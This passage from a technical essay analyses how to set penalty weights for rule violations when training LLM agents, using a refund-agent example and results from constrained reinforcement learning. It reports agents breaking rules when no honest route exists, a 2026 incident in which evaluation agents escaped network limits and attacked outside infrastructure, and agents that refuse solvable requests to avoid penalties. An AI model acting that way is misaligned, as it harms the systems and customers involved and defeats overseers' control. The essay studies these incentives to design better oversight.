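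In this formula, v measures severity. Ten checks each carry a weight between 0.1 and 0.5, and v is the sum of the weights of the checks an answer fails, capped at 1. (Failing to address the customer's need can add a little more.) The heaviest weight, 0.5, applies to breaches of mandatory rules and to forbidden disclosures, such as telling an invited friend how much the inviter will receive. One such breach gives a factor of 0.7, so an otherwise perfect answer keeps 70% of its reward. Two bring the factor down to its floor of 0.4, and further breaches don't lower it.

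These weights imply an exchange rate, just as λ does. A forbidden disclosure raises the score whenever it raises the underlying mark by more than 43%, because 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1. An answer with a mark of 0.9 and one grave breach scores 0.63, more than an answer with a mark of 0.6 and no breach.

The floor does help in training. This agent learned by GRPO, with eight attempts at each conversation. If all eight broke a rule, a gate would give them all 0 and the algorithm would learn nothing. With a floor, the better answers still score higher.

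Stoianov and colleagues first added a factor with this floor to an earlier version of the reward, basing the factor on a language model's overall verdict on compliance. The share of text answers flagged for unsupported statements or broken rules fell from 26.7% to 17.2%. Replacing that verdict with the weighted checks in a later version lowered the share from 12.3% to 8.1%, though that version also changed how the reward treated the customer's intent. The experiments did not compare the multiplier with a deduction or a zero gate, so they can't show which works best. The final agent still broke a response rule in 6.3% of its text answers on the offline test.

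The company also applied a limit on the violation rate after training. Fewer than 5% of the conversation segments its experts reviewed could contain a critical error, and the agent passed with 0.7% of 722 segments. The agent could only look things up, so the worst it could do was give a wrong or indiscreet answer. Losing 30% of the reward is easier to defend as a penalty for an indiscreet answer than for an unchecked payment.

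### When the agent cannot succeed honestly

Some customers can't pass the identity check, which leaves the agent no permitted way to issue the refund. If it stops, it scores 0. If it sends the refund anyway, a gate gives it 0 when the scorer detects the violation and 1 when the scorer misses it. Under the gate, breaking the rule is therefore never worse than stopping, and it is better on average if the scorer ever misses a violation. A multiplier with a floor strengthens the incentive to break the rule, because with a factor of 0.7 the agent earns 0.7 even when caught. Under a fixed deduction of 5, the agent scores −4 when caught.

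Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, derive the general version of this result. They start from a standard idea in the economics of crime, that people are deterred from an offence when the size of the sanction times the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain. A larger sanction can therefore make up for fewer inspections. With people this soon reaches a limit, because nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth. No such limit applies to an AI agent, because the company that trains it writes the objective and can deduct as many points as it likes.

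Gans and Holden compare scalable sanctions like these with sanctions that can take away no more than the task reward, as a gate does. With scalable sanctions, even rare inspections can deter every type of agent in the model if evidence of a violation survives and the agent can't learn in advance when an inspection will come. Capped sanctions fail when a task has no authorised solution. If stopping earns nothing and making an unauthorised attempt doesn't itself reduce the agent's payoff, the attempt is never worse than stopping, and it is strictly better unless detection is certain.

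They apply this to an incident of July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents' task was to exploit designated weaknesses in software and submit the answer strings they found, called flags. Most of the tasks they discussed on a shared message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The grader gave credit only for a correct flag. The agents expected to be disqualified for taking an unauthorised route, which would lose them at most the credit for the task. On Gans and Holden's reading, an unauthorised attempt was therefore never worse than stopping. Agents that believed they were already disqualified had no more credit to lose, so a second violation again carried no further penalty.

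This reading fits the facts but doesn't establish why the agents acted as they did. The model assumes that an agent ranks its actions by their payoffs, and Gans and Holden accept that a nominal sanction need not change that ranking. The agents also expected disqualification under the rules of the evaluation, which is different from a term in the score that trained them. Many of the agents had already obtained their flags by unauthorised means and kept attacking other systems, so credit for a flag can't be the whole explanation.

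*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) illustrates that sanctions can have little effect on an agent whose goals don't include avoiding them. In its simulated society of AI agents, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and kept committing crimes. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. When a penalty is part of the training score, the optimiser changes the agent to avoid it, but a warning of punishment that a trained agent reads during an episode may have no such effect.

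Another remedy in the model, besides a larger sanction, is to give the agent credit for stopping. Suppose the scorer catches nine violations out of ten. Under a gate, an unchecked refund that would otherwise succeed receives an average reward of 0.10, so a credit of 0.20 for declining makes declining the better choice. After the incident, OpenAI said it was expanding the use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

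The agent may collect the credit for refusing tasks it could have finished. At 0.20 per refusal, Cautious would gain 12 points per hundred episodes, about half of them from requests that Careful would have resolved. Some scorers already reward inaction unintentionally. Rana and Ivanov note that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench because the scorer accepts empty responses.

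The credit should therefore depend on whether the task had an honest solution, and scoring requires knowing or estimating this. Stoianov and colleagues built a rough version of this into their reward. When a simple test identifies an honest refusal of an unanswerable request, the scorer counts the reply as covering at least half of the necessary information. Handing the customer to a human operator scores zero except in set circumstances, such as when the customer has asked for one.

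## How large the penalty must be

With a fixed deduction, the developer chooses only the penalty weight λ. The value needed to select a given policy depends on the alternative policies, and the developer can calculate it from each policy's success rate and violation rate alone.

### The break-even penalty

Suppose that policy 2 succeeds more often than policy 1 but also breaks the rule more often. Their average scores are R₁ − λv₁ and R₂ − λv₂, where R is the average task reward and v the violation rate. The scores are equal when

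λ = (R₂ − R₁) / (v₂ − v₁)

The break-even penalty is the value of λ at which the two policies score the same. Policy 1 scores higher at any larger λ, and policy 2 at any smaller one. If one policy has both the higher success rate and the lower violation rate, it scores higher at every λ.

For the refund agent, this gives the same thresholds as the earlier comparison. Careful and Shortcut score equally at λ = 0.20/0.08 = 2.5, and Careful and Cautious score equally at λ = 0.30/0.02 = 15. Careful therefore has the best score only when λ is between 2.5 and 15. Cautious and Shortcut score equally at λ = 5, but Careful scores higher than both there.

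The interval depends heavily on how often Careful slips:

| Careful's violation rate | Careful beats Shortcut when λ is above | Careful beats Cautious when λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2 | 30 |
| 2% | 2.5 | 15 |
| 4% | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| 6% | 5 | 5 |

At a violation rate of 6%, the two ends of the range for λ meet, and at any higher rate no λ selects Careful. The upper end is more sensitive to errors in this rate, and an error of one percentage point can double it.

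The interval depends only on what the available policies achieve, not on the harm that an unchecked refund does, so it would be the same for refunds of $10 and of $10,000. A λ inside the interval therefore selects Careful from this list, but it may still set an exchange rate that the shop would reject.

### A bound for unknown rivals

Optimisers produce policies that nobody has listed in advance, so a developer may want a λ that works against all of them. A simple bound on λ exists if the task reward lies between 0 and 1, at least one policy never breaks the rule, and every policy that breaks the rule does so in at least a fraction η of its episodes.

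The clean policy then scores at least 0, because it receives some task reward and no penalty. Any other policy scores at most 1 − λη, even if it completes every task. If λ is above 1/η, that maximum is below zero, so the best-scoring policy must be clean. If the developer knows that a clean policy achieves an average reward of R₀, the weight λ only needs to exceed (1 − R₀)/η.

For the three refund policies, η is 0.02, the violation rate of Careful. The bound on the penalty is 50, or 30 when Cautious's 40% success rate is included. The optimum actually switches to Cautious at a penalty of 15. The bound is higher because it covers the possibility of a policy that resolves every request with only 2% violations, which none of the three does. The bound is meant for developers who want a hard constraint, and those who prefer Careful need a penalty below 15.

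No policy has a violation rate between zero and η. Such a gap always exists for a finite list of policies and for a fully deterministic agent on a fixed set of tasks. If the agent runs once on each of 500 tasks, its violation rate is either zero or at least 1/500, so any λ above 500 is large enough.

### Language models and the missing gap

A language model has no such gap in general. At each step it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and the usual formula never gives exactly zero, so every sequence of tokens has some probability, including the command for an unchecked refund. Training can lower that probability from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, then to one in a million, and so on. For every proposed η, some setting of the weights has a violation rate below it, and a policy that never breaks the rule may not exist at all. Some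 sampling software discards the least likely tokens, which gives them a probability of exactly zero, but this only applies to tokens that the model already made unlikely.

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) examines what a penalty can achieve when agents earn a bonus for varying their actions, a common device in reinforcement learning. A "temperature" sets the size of the bonus. The best policy under such a bonus gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty enforces the rule exactly. But for any tolerance δ above zero, there is a finite penalty beyond which the best policy gives each unsafe action a probability of at most δ.

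A single choice shows how the penalty and the temperature trade off. Suppose the agent either checks the customer's identity or skips the check, and skipping adds g to its expected task reward. At temperature α, the best policy skips with odds of e^((g − λ)/α) to one. Solving for λ gives the penalty that brings those odds down to δ:

λ = g + α ln(1/δ)

With g = 0.2 and a temperature of α = 0.1, keeping the odds of a violation to one in a thousand requires a penalty of 0.89, and one in a million requires 1.58. At α = 1, the same targets require 7.1 and 14. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the target odds, but it rises almost in proportion to temperature. Massiani and colleagues found a similar conflict between penalty and temperature over many steps in a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, where a high enough temperature eventually overcame any fixed penalty.

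Above some finite penalty, the most probable action in each state is provably safe. This suggests having a trained agent always take its most probable action instead of sampling its actions. The proof assumes an exactly optimal policy and an environment that responds the same way every time, and an LLM agent talking to customers has neither.

### Four published thresholds

Without the bonus for varied actions, a finite penalty can enforce a rule exactly. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves this for deterministic systems in which the agent can avoid failure for ever from its starting point. Some states make failure unavoidable before it happens, as when a robot has just driven off a ledge. The proof assumes that failure follows within some maximum time T of entering such a state. The agent also discounts the future, so a reward or penalty that arrives after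 a time t counts for only e^(−t/τ) of its value, where a larger τ means a more far-sighted agent.

The penalty must then exceed

(Aτ − W) e^(T/τ) − Aτ

Here A is the highest reward per unit of time that the agent can earn on its way to failure, and W is the lowest value of the best safe behaviour across all states where safety is still possible. The exponential term makes the penalty large enough to offset discounting, since the penalty arrives up to T too late.

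In the paper's example, a robot on a shelf loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, 5 time units away, and gains 1 point per unit of time while falling. With τ = 1 and a fall that lasts 1 time unit, the penalty for hitting the floor must exceed 4.4. If the fall lasts 10 units, the threshold is about 44,000. For a more far-sighted robot, with τ = 10, the threshold for the same 10-unit fall is about 28.

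The penalised score for a whole episode avoids this exponential because it subtracts all of λ from the total, no matter how late in the episode the violation is discovered. Developers who train on discounted step-by-step rewards still face it. Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the earliest event in the chain that leads to failure. For the shop, that would be the refund command rather than the customer's later complaint.

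Rewarding partial progress can raise the penalty needed to prevent violations. In one satellite simulation, when the only reward was for reaching the target orbit, any penalty above zero kept the satellite safe. When the satellite instead earned a reward of 1 for being near the right height, whatever its speed, the necessary penalty rose to 111, because it could now collect reward on trajectories that could no longer avoid failure. An agent that earns credit for intermediate steps can likewise collect it on the way to a violation.

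Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, also assume a deterministic environment and a limit on how long an inevitable failure can take, here H steps. Their illustration is a car that is already too close to a pedestrian to brake in time. After a violation, the agent can do nothing more and loses C points at every step for ever. A step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous one's, and every ordinary reward lies between r_min and r_max. The penalty must satisfy

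C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

The proof compares the best case for an unsafe action, which is the maximum reward for H steps and then −C for ever, with the worst case for a safe action, which is the minimum reward for ever. With rewards from 0 to 1 and the paper's settings of γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed 0.106. This is far smaller than the shelf robot's 44,000, but the penalty applies at every remaining step, giving a discounted total of about 10.6 at the moment of violation. If failure can take 100 steps, the figures are 1.73 per step and 173 in total.

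Customers are not deterministic, and neither are many robots. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for chance and aim for the lowest possible probability of an unsafe ending, whether or not that probability is zero. Their threshold for the reward at an unsafe ending, the Minmax penalty, is

(r_min − r_max) × D/C

or r_min, if that is lower. D is the largest expected number of steps that a policy can take to finish. C, here a measure of control and not a penalty, is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. (Taken literally, the definition makes C zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, so the formula is useful only if such pairs don't count.) With step rewards between −1 and 0, a maximum of 20 steps and full control, C = 1 and the threshold is −20. If the closest pair of policies differs by only 10 percentage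 points in safety, C = 0.1 and it is −200.

This is the 1/η bound in a more general form. The difference in total task reward between two policies is at most the reward range times D, which is 1 for the refund agent. The smallest difference in violation rate is 0.02, so the bound is again 1/0.02 = 50. Like the 1/η bound, it guarantees the fewest violations but doesn't account for what the agent gives up to achieve them. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim the converse, that any smaller penalty produces an unsafe policy. This can't be true in general, since an agent whose safest route is also its most rewarding one needs no penalty.

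In practice nobody knows D or C, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues' algorithm sets C to 1 and estimates the rest from the agent's predictions of future reward during training. In a simulated navigation task, agents trained with it collided with obstacles far less often than those trained with three standard methods, but earned less reward. The algorithm applies only when an unsafe event ends the episode, and the researchers describe the resulting policies as very risk-averse.

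The most useful threshold for a language model replaces the gap with a tolerance. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, track the cost that an agent has run up so far and penalise any episode whose total exceeds a limit c. To keep the share of such episodes at or below α, it is enough that

λ ≥ (Ψ* − Ψ₀)/(αc)

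Ψ* is the best average reward without any constraint, and Ψ₀ is the best average reward of a policy that never exceeds the limit. If a violation either happens or doesn't, and each one subtracts λ from the reward, then the policy with the highest average reward after penalties scores at least Ψ₀, because a policy that never exceeds the limit can reach Ψ₀ without penalties. Its task reward is at most Ψ*, so it loses at most Ψ* − Ψ₀ to penalties, and its violation rate is at most (Ψ* − Ψ₀)/λ.

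For the refund agent, Ψ* is 0.90 and Ψ₀ is 0.40, so a tolerance of 2% gives λ = 0.50/0.02 = 25. The guarantee holds at this penalty, but Cautious wins with no violations, even though Careful is also within the tolerance and resolves 30 more requests per hundred. A penalty that guarantees the tolerance can be much larger than necessary, and the excess reduces task success.

If the developer knows only that one available policy, doing nothing, breaks no rules, then Ψ₀ is at least 0 and Ψ* is at most 1. The best-scoring policy therefore has a violation rate of at most 1/λ.

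As the cost limit c in the formula shows, λ has no meaning without the units of the violation. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports a test of this in a grid world with holes. The weight needed depended more on the cost assigned to falling into a hole than on how small a violation the designer would accept, though the theory had suggested that the accepted violation would have a strong effect. A lower cost called for a larger weight. A weight from another project is therefore useful only if the rewards and costs have the same scale, and some training methods rescale the score again before using it.

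### When declining becomes the best policy

In *Safe Value Functions*, a penalty above the threshold can be as large as the designer likes, because a safe controller never incurs it. This no longer holds when accidents can happen. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance in systems where no behaviour is sure to avoid failure.

Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 refund requests are easy and 600 are hard. Careful resolves all the easy ones and 300 of the hard ones, with 20 accidental violations, all in hard cases. On average, attempting a hard case gains 0.50 from success and loses λ/30 in penalties, while apologising scores 0. Careful and Cautious differ only in the hard cases, so they break even at λ = 15. Above λ = 15, the agent scores more by apologising than by trying, even if it cannot be more careful.

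An agent that can tell risky cases from safer ones has a better option than refusing them all. Suppose half of the hard cases involve customers who gave an old address, and attempts at these bring 180 successes and 5 violations. The other half involve customers who argue about the check, and bring 120 successes and 15 violations. The first group is worth attempting up to λ = 180/5 = 36, and the second only up to λ = 120/15 = 8. A fourth policy, Selective, attempts the old-address cases and declines the arguments:

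| Policy | Task success | Violation rate | Has the best score when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.90 | 0.10 | below 2.5 |
| Careful | 0.70 | 0.02 | between 2.5 and 8 |
| Selective | 0.58 | 0.005 | between 8 and 36 |
| Cautious | 0.40 | 0 | above 36 |

Adding a policy can only narrow an existing policy's interval, and adding Selective lowers Careful's upper limit from 15 to 8. With Selective available, a high penalty also leaves fewer requests unresolved. At λ = 20, the shop's agent now resolves 58% of requests instead of 40%.

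Exams that deduct marks for wrong answers create the same incentive to leave questions blank. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this incentive deliberately. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would lose t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above t. Equivalently, a penalty of λ sets the threshold at λ/(1 + λ) (*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, 2026). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3, 90% for 9 and 99% for 99. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but their formula gives 3.) At λ = 99, a model that is right 98% of the time on some type of question should never answer questions of that type.

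Real models can fall well short of such a bar. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, put this scoring rule in the prompts of 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). At the 75% target, all 12 scored lower than a model that abstains from every question. When instructed never to abstain, they answered only 35% to 61% of the questions correctly. An optimiser could have raised any model's score by making it abstain every time. Moon cites another 2026 study in which reinforcement learning did collapse in this way.

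These 12 models only read the rule in their prompts, and the stated target had little effect. At the 75% target, adding a line to the prompt that restricted replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* also kept giving wrong answers when the penalty for a mistake far exceeded the reward for a success. The break-even arithmetic predicts where an optimiser will push an agent, but not what an agent will do when it reads the value of λ.

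Even training may not produce the selective behaviour. When Moon trained one 7-billion-parameter model on decisions that matched the stated target, the model did not follow new targets consistently. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which trains a model on a rule of this type, points out that the rule gives the model an incentive but not knowledge of its true chance of success. If the refund agent can't tell an old address from a fraudster's guess, Selective isn't available to it, and a high penalty leads to Cautious.

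### Why not just make it huge?

Under the assumptions of *Safe Value Functions*, λ could be set to a million without calculating how large it must be. The paper assumes that a useful policy exists that never breaks the rule, and that the optimiser finds it exactly. A rule about the agent's own actions may come close to meeting these assumptions, but blocking the forbidden action would then be more direct.

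If an agent sometimes breaks rules by accident, a very large penalty makes declining cases the higher-scoring choice. At λ = 1,000, a hard case with a 50% chance of success is worth attempting only if the chance of a violation is below one in 2,000. Even in the old-address cases, the safer half of the hard cases, that chance is one in 60. At λ = 1,000,000, an agent that resolves every easy case still scores more by refusing them if its chance of a violation is above one in a million, and few developers could show that a language model's chance is lower.

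A large penalty also makes it hard to rank policies by their test scores. At λ = 1,000, a single violation in 500 test episodes lowers the average score by 2 points, twice the range of the task reward. A policy that breaks the rule in one of every thousand episodes on average has about a 61% chance of completing 500 without a violation, so luck can decide the ranking, as it can under strict priority.

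Large penalties also make learning harder. In a small grid world with a patch of lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared penalties from 0 to 5 and found that small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a different way to handle constraints, notes that large penalty coefficients can make training updates noisier and policies too conservative. In the extreme case, where Li and Shi trained with a penalty and no task reward, every run ended with zero success.

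A larger penalty weight may not prevent the worst violations. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) fine-tuned language models under constraints that apply to each training example. Raising a fixed penalty on the average violation reduced the moderate violations but left a few large ones almost unchanged. Those violations varied in size, whereas an identity check is either done or not, so the result doesn't carry over exactly.

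A very large λ is reasonable if the developer would accept an agent that declines almost everything. Otherwise, there is an upper limit on λ, and the developer should work out what it is.

### Choosing the weight

The calculation needs measured rates for real competing agents, and these should include one that refuses every request. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) applied an automatic set of rules to published transcripts of a GPT-4.1-mini agent on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The rules found attempts at forbidden actions in 48 of 200 episodes (24%). In 20 of the 50 tasks, the correct outcome was to refuse and change nothing, so an agent that refused everything could succeed in 40% of them. If each attempt counts as a violation, the refusing agent would score higher than the GPT-4.1-mini agent at any λ above 0.60/0.24 = 2.5, even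 if the GPT-4.1-mini agent completed every task.

A developer can choose λ in six steps:

1. Pick the rivals. Besides the policy that the developer wants, the list should contain one optimised for task success alone, which will show the available shortcuts, and one that declines every difficult request.
2. Run them all on the same tasks and record success and violation rates, with their uncertainty. If Careful breaks the rule in 10 of 500 episodes, its true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 1% and 3.7%. Even a policy with no violations in 500 episodes could have a true rate of up to about 0.6%.
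3. Compute the interval. Its lower end is the highest break-even penalty against any rival with more violations, and its upper end is the lowest break-even penalty against any rival with fewer. For the original three policies it runs from 2.5 to 15. Allowing for the uncertainty about Careful, only values between about 3.2 and 8.1 are safe choices.
4. Check whether the interval is empty. If the lower end is above the upper end, no fixed weight selects the policy, and the developer has to change something other than λ.
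5. Compare a value inside the interval with the violation rate that the shop could tolerate. At λ = 5, the general guarantee is only that the best-scoring policy breaks the rule in at most 20% of episodes. To guarantee 1% against any rival, given that Cautious resolves 40% of requests, λ would have to be 0.60/0.01 = 60, and Careful loses to Cautious long before that. No single weight both selects Careful and gives that guarantee.
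6. Repeat the calculation with whatever policy the optimiser returns. At λ = 5, a new policy that resolved every request with violations in 7% of episodes would score 0.65 and replace Careful.

These steps treat the recorded violations as the real ones, so any violations that the scorer misses will make the chosen λ too low.

Whatever the penalty weight, the developer should report the success rate and the violation rate alongside the score, because agents with different rates can get the same score. For example, Careful scores 0.60 at λ = 5, but so does an agent that resolves every request and skips the check in 8% of episodes.

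## When no fixed weight gives the wanted behaviour

The interval of suitable penalty weights can be empty. For example, if Careful breaks the rule in more than 6% of its episodes, no value of λ gives the best score to the policy the developer wants, so more precise measurement doesn't help. A plot of the policies shows when the interval is empty.

### The outer edge

Each policy is a point on a graph with violation rate on the horizontal axis and task success on the vertical axis. Good policies lie towards the top left. Cautious is at (0, 0.40), Careful at (0.02, 0.70) and Shortcut at (0.10, 0.90).

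Policies with the same penalised score lie on a straight line of slope λ, since one extra percentage point of violations cancels λ extra points of success. The best policy at a given λ is the first point that a line of that slope touches as it moves down from above. A shallow line touches Shortcut first, a steeper one touches Careful, and a very steep one touches Cautious.

Whatever its slope, the line can only touch the outer edge of the points, which is the path of a string stretched tightly over them from above. A policy whose point lies below the string never has the best score at any fixed weight.

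Suppose the shop also has a policy called Hesitant, which starts on the hard cases but gives up on most of them at the first difficulty. It resolves 50% of requests and breaks the rule in 1% of episodes.

| Policy | Task success | Violation rate | Score at λ = 1 | At λ = 10 | At λ = 15 | At λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Hesitant | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
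| Careful | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Shortcut | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.60 | −1.10 |

Hesitant scores higher than Cautious only when λ is below 10, and higher than Careful only when λ is above 20, so no value of λ gives it the highest score. Yet a shop that limits the violation rate to 1% would choose it from these four policies. It is also Pareto-optimal among them, meaning none of the others does better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

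Hesitant lies below the straight line from Cautious to Careful, which passes over it at a success rate of 0.55. This happens because the gains from breaking the rule accelerate: the first percentage point of violations adds 10 percentage points of success, and the second adds 20. If each further violation added less success than the one before, no policy would lie below a line joining two others.

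Research on language models often cites this limitation. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives the sliding-line explanation for any number of goals, using a flat surface instead of a line. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) cites the limitation as a reason not to train tool-using agents with fixed weights.

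### An example with one variable

The dent can cover the whole trade-off curve except its two ends. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, shows this with a problem adapted from blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova. A variable x ranges from 0 to π/2 (about 1.57). The task is to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. For an agent, cos x would be the share of tasks it fails and sin x its violation rate. Increasing x reduces failures but increases violations.

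When the limit is imposed as an explicit constraint, the solution is the largest x it allows, arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, x is about 0.52 and cos x is about 0.87.

The fixed-penalty version drops the limit and minimises cos x + c sin x, where the coefficient c does the job of λ:

1. The second derivative is −cos x − c sin x, which is negative between the ends of the range. The curve is therefore an arch, and an arch is lowest at one of its ends.
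2. The total is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2.
3. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds every limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, with no violations and no progress on the task. At c = 1 the two ends tie.

So no coefficient gives the wanted point, arcsin ε. The most promising candidate is ε/√(1 − ε²), the rate at which the task result would improve as the limit is relaxed slightly. This coefficient would be correct in a well-behaved problem, but here it gives arcsin ε the highest total in the range, which is the worst. For ε = 0.5, the coefficient is 0.58 and the total at the wanted point is 1.15.

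The example is artificial and doesn't show that real agents have trade-offs of this shape. Checking is hard because, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, a developer can only find out whether there is a dent near the limit by working out the trade-off there, which amounts to solving the constrained problem.

### Searching for the weight

Even when the trade-off curve has no dent, a developer with a limit in mind has to find the matching penalty coefficient by trial, because the limit doesn't appear in the score. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to classify images of handwritten digits while keeping at most 50% of its weights active. A coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% active, and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. They then searched between the two by bisection. Five more runs left 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5% active, so the search took seven complete training runs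 in total.

The last run counts as a success only because the experiment allowed a deviation of one percentage point from the target. Accuracy on the training images was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, so the network with 25.3% active weights already met the requirement with no visible loss of accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that the coefficient is an awkward way to set a limit, but not that a poor choice of coefficient hurts performance. Each run took only about eight minutes, but seven runs would be a serious burden for an agent that needs 200,000 episodes for each.

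In a second experiment, a simple classifier sorted 400 points into two equal classes, and its average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 fixed coefficients between 0 and 100. The 14 smallest left the average between 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. The coefficient that came closest to 70% gave an average of 75% and an accuracy of 74%. A method that adapts the coefficient during training reached 70% with an accuracy of 84% for 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried.

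They concede that a finer sweep might well have found a coefficient that works. Most of the successful adaptive runs settled at about 1.83, between two adjacent sweep values, 1 and 2.15. The range of usable coefficients was probably just narrow, which more searching would solve, though it would not solve a dent in the trade-off curve.

### Limits on averages

The standard way to state a limit formally is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task as a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds one or more costs and sets a limit on the average of each. For the refund agent, with d as the limit:

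maximise average R, subject to violation rate ≤ d

If d is 1% and only the four policies exist, the answer is Hesitant. But the definition allows any policy, including random ones. Tossing a coin to choose between Careful and Cautious resolves 55% of requests, which is more than Hesitant resolves at the same violation rate. Changing the odds gives the other points on the straight line between Cautious and Careful, and mixtures of this kind fill in every dent.

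*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves a general version for tasks with finitely many states and actions, under a standard technical condition. The averages that policies can achieve form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Each edge along the Pareto-optimal boundary corresponds to random mixtures of two deterministic policies that differ in a single state.

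Whether fixed weights miss good trade-offs depends on which policies are allowed. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies when only deterministic policies are allowed, but cover all of them when policies can randomise. Qiu and colleagues warn that even then, the weights may give little control over which policy the optimisation produces.

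### Why the right weight only produces a tie

At λ = 15, Cautious, Careful and every mixture of the two score 0.40. Careful has the best score slightly below 15, and Cautious has the best score slightly above it. Careful's violation rate of 2% is over the shop's limit. The half-and-half mixture never has the best score on its own. An optimiser running at exactly λ = 15 could return it, but could just as well return Careful.

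*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an even smaller example. An agent starts on the left or the right, and only its first step counts towards two rewards. On the right, it has no choice and earns 1 point on each reward. On the left, it can stay and earn 0 on each, or move right and earn 1 on the first and −1 on the second. The goal is to maximise the average first reward while keeping the average second reward at 0 or above.

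Suppose the agent starts on the left 80% of the time. If it always moves, its second reward averages −0.6, which breaks the limit. If it always stays, it meets the limit but averages only 0.2 on the first reward. If it moves with probability 1/4, the second reward averages 0 and the first averages 0.4, twice what any deterministic policy that meets the limit can earn.

If a fixed weight λ on the second reward replaces the limit, each move adds 1 − λ to the total. Always moving is then best when λ is below 1, and always staying is best when λ is above 1. At λ = 1, every probability of moving gives the same total, so nothing in the score would lead an optimiser to one in four.

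Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier solves the constrained problem. A problem with a single reward always has an optimal deterministic policy. If no deterministic policy solves the constrained problem, then even at the right multiplier, at least one policy that doesn't solve it ties for the top score. Little randomness is needed, because with n limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. A single critical rule therefore requires randomness in at most one state.

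Requirements other than rules for agents can also cause such problems. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at its base. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to base. Choosing at random between its two options at every step is optimal, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

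A weighted sum gives the robot 1 point for each step at the base and λ₁ or λ₂ points for each step in the first or second region. When both weights are below 1, the robot does best by returning to base as often as it can, which is half of the time. When either is above 1, it does best by staying forever in the region with the higher weight. When both equal 1, every policy scores the same, including one that never visits the second region. The policy that is optimal under the requirements is one of these, but the weighted sum cannot distinguish it from the others. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep changing the weights while the robot operates, so that it switches between policies and meets the requirements over time.

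In this example, the robot can also spend a third of its time in each place without randomness, by repeating a fixed rota of two steps in one region, one at the base, two in the other region and one at the base. To follow the rota, it has to remember where it has just been, and the deterministic policies in these theorems have no such memory.

### What this means for a language model

Language models choose their tokens at random, so a single agent could in principle behave like the coin-toss mixture, but training at a fixed λ doesn't steer it towards the right odds. Prompt search has a different problem, because it returns one prompt from a finite pool, and a pool can have dents like the one around Hesitant. The developer can still create a mixture outside the model by sending half the conversations to each of two agents.

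Szepesvári notes that randomisation can be hard to defend where people expect accountability. In the shop, a customer's chance of getting real help would depend on a coin toss. Dividing the cases by a relevant feature is fairer and often works better. Selective, which declines only the arguments about the check, resolves 58% of requests and has violations in 0.5% of episodes, better than the coin toss on both measures.

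### Penalising only the excess

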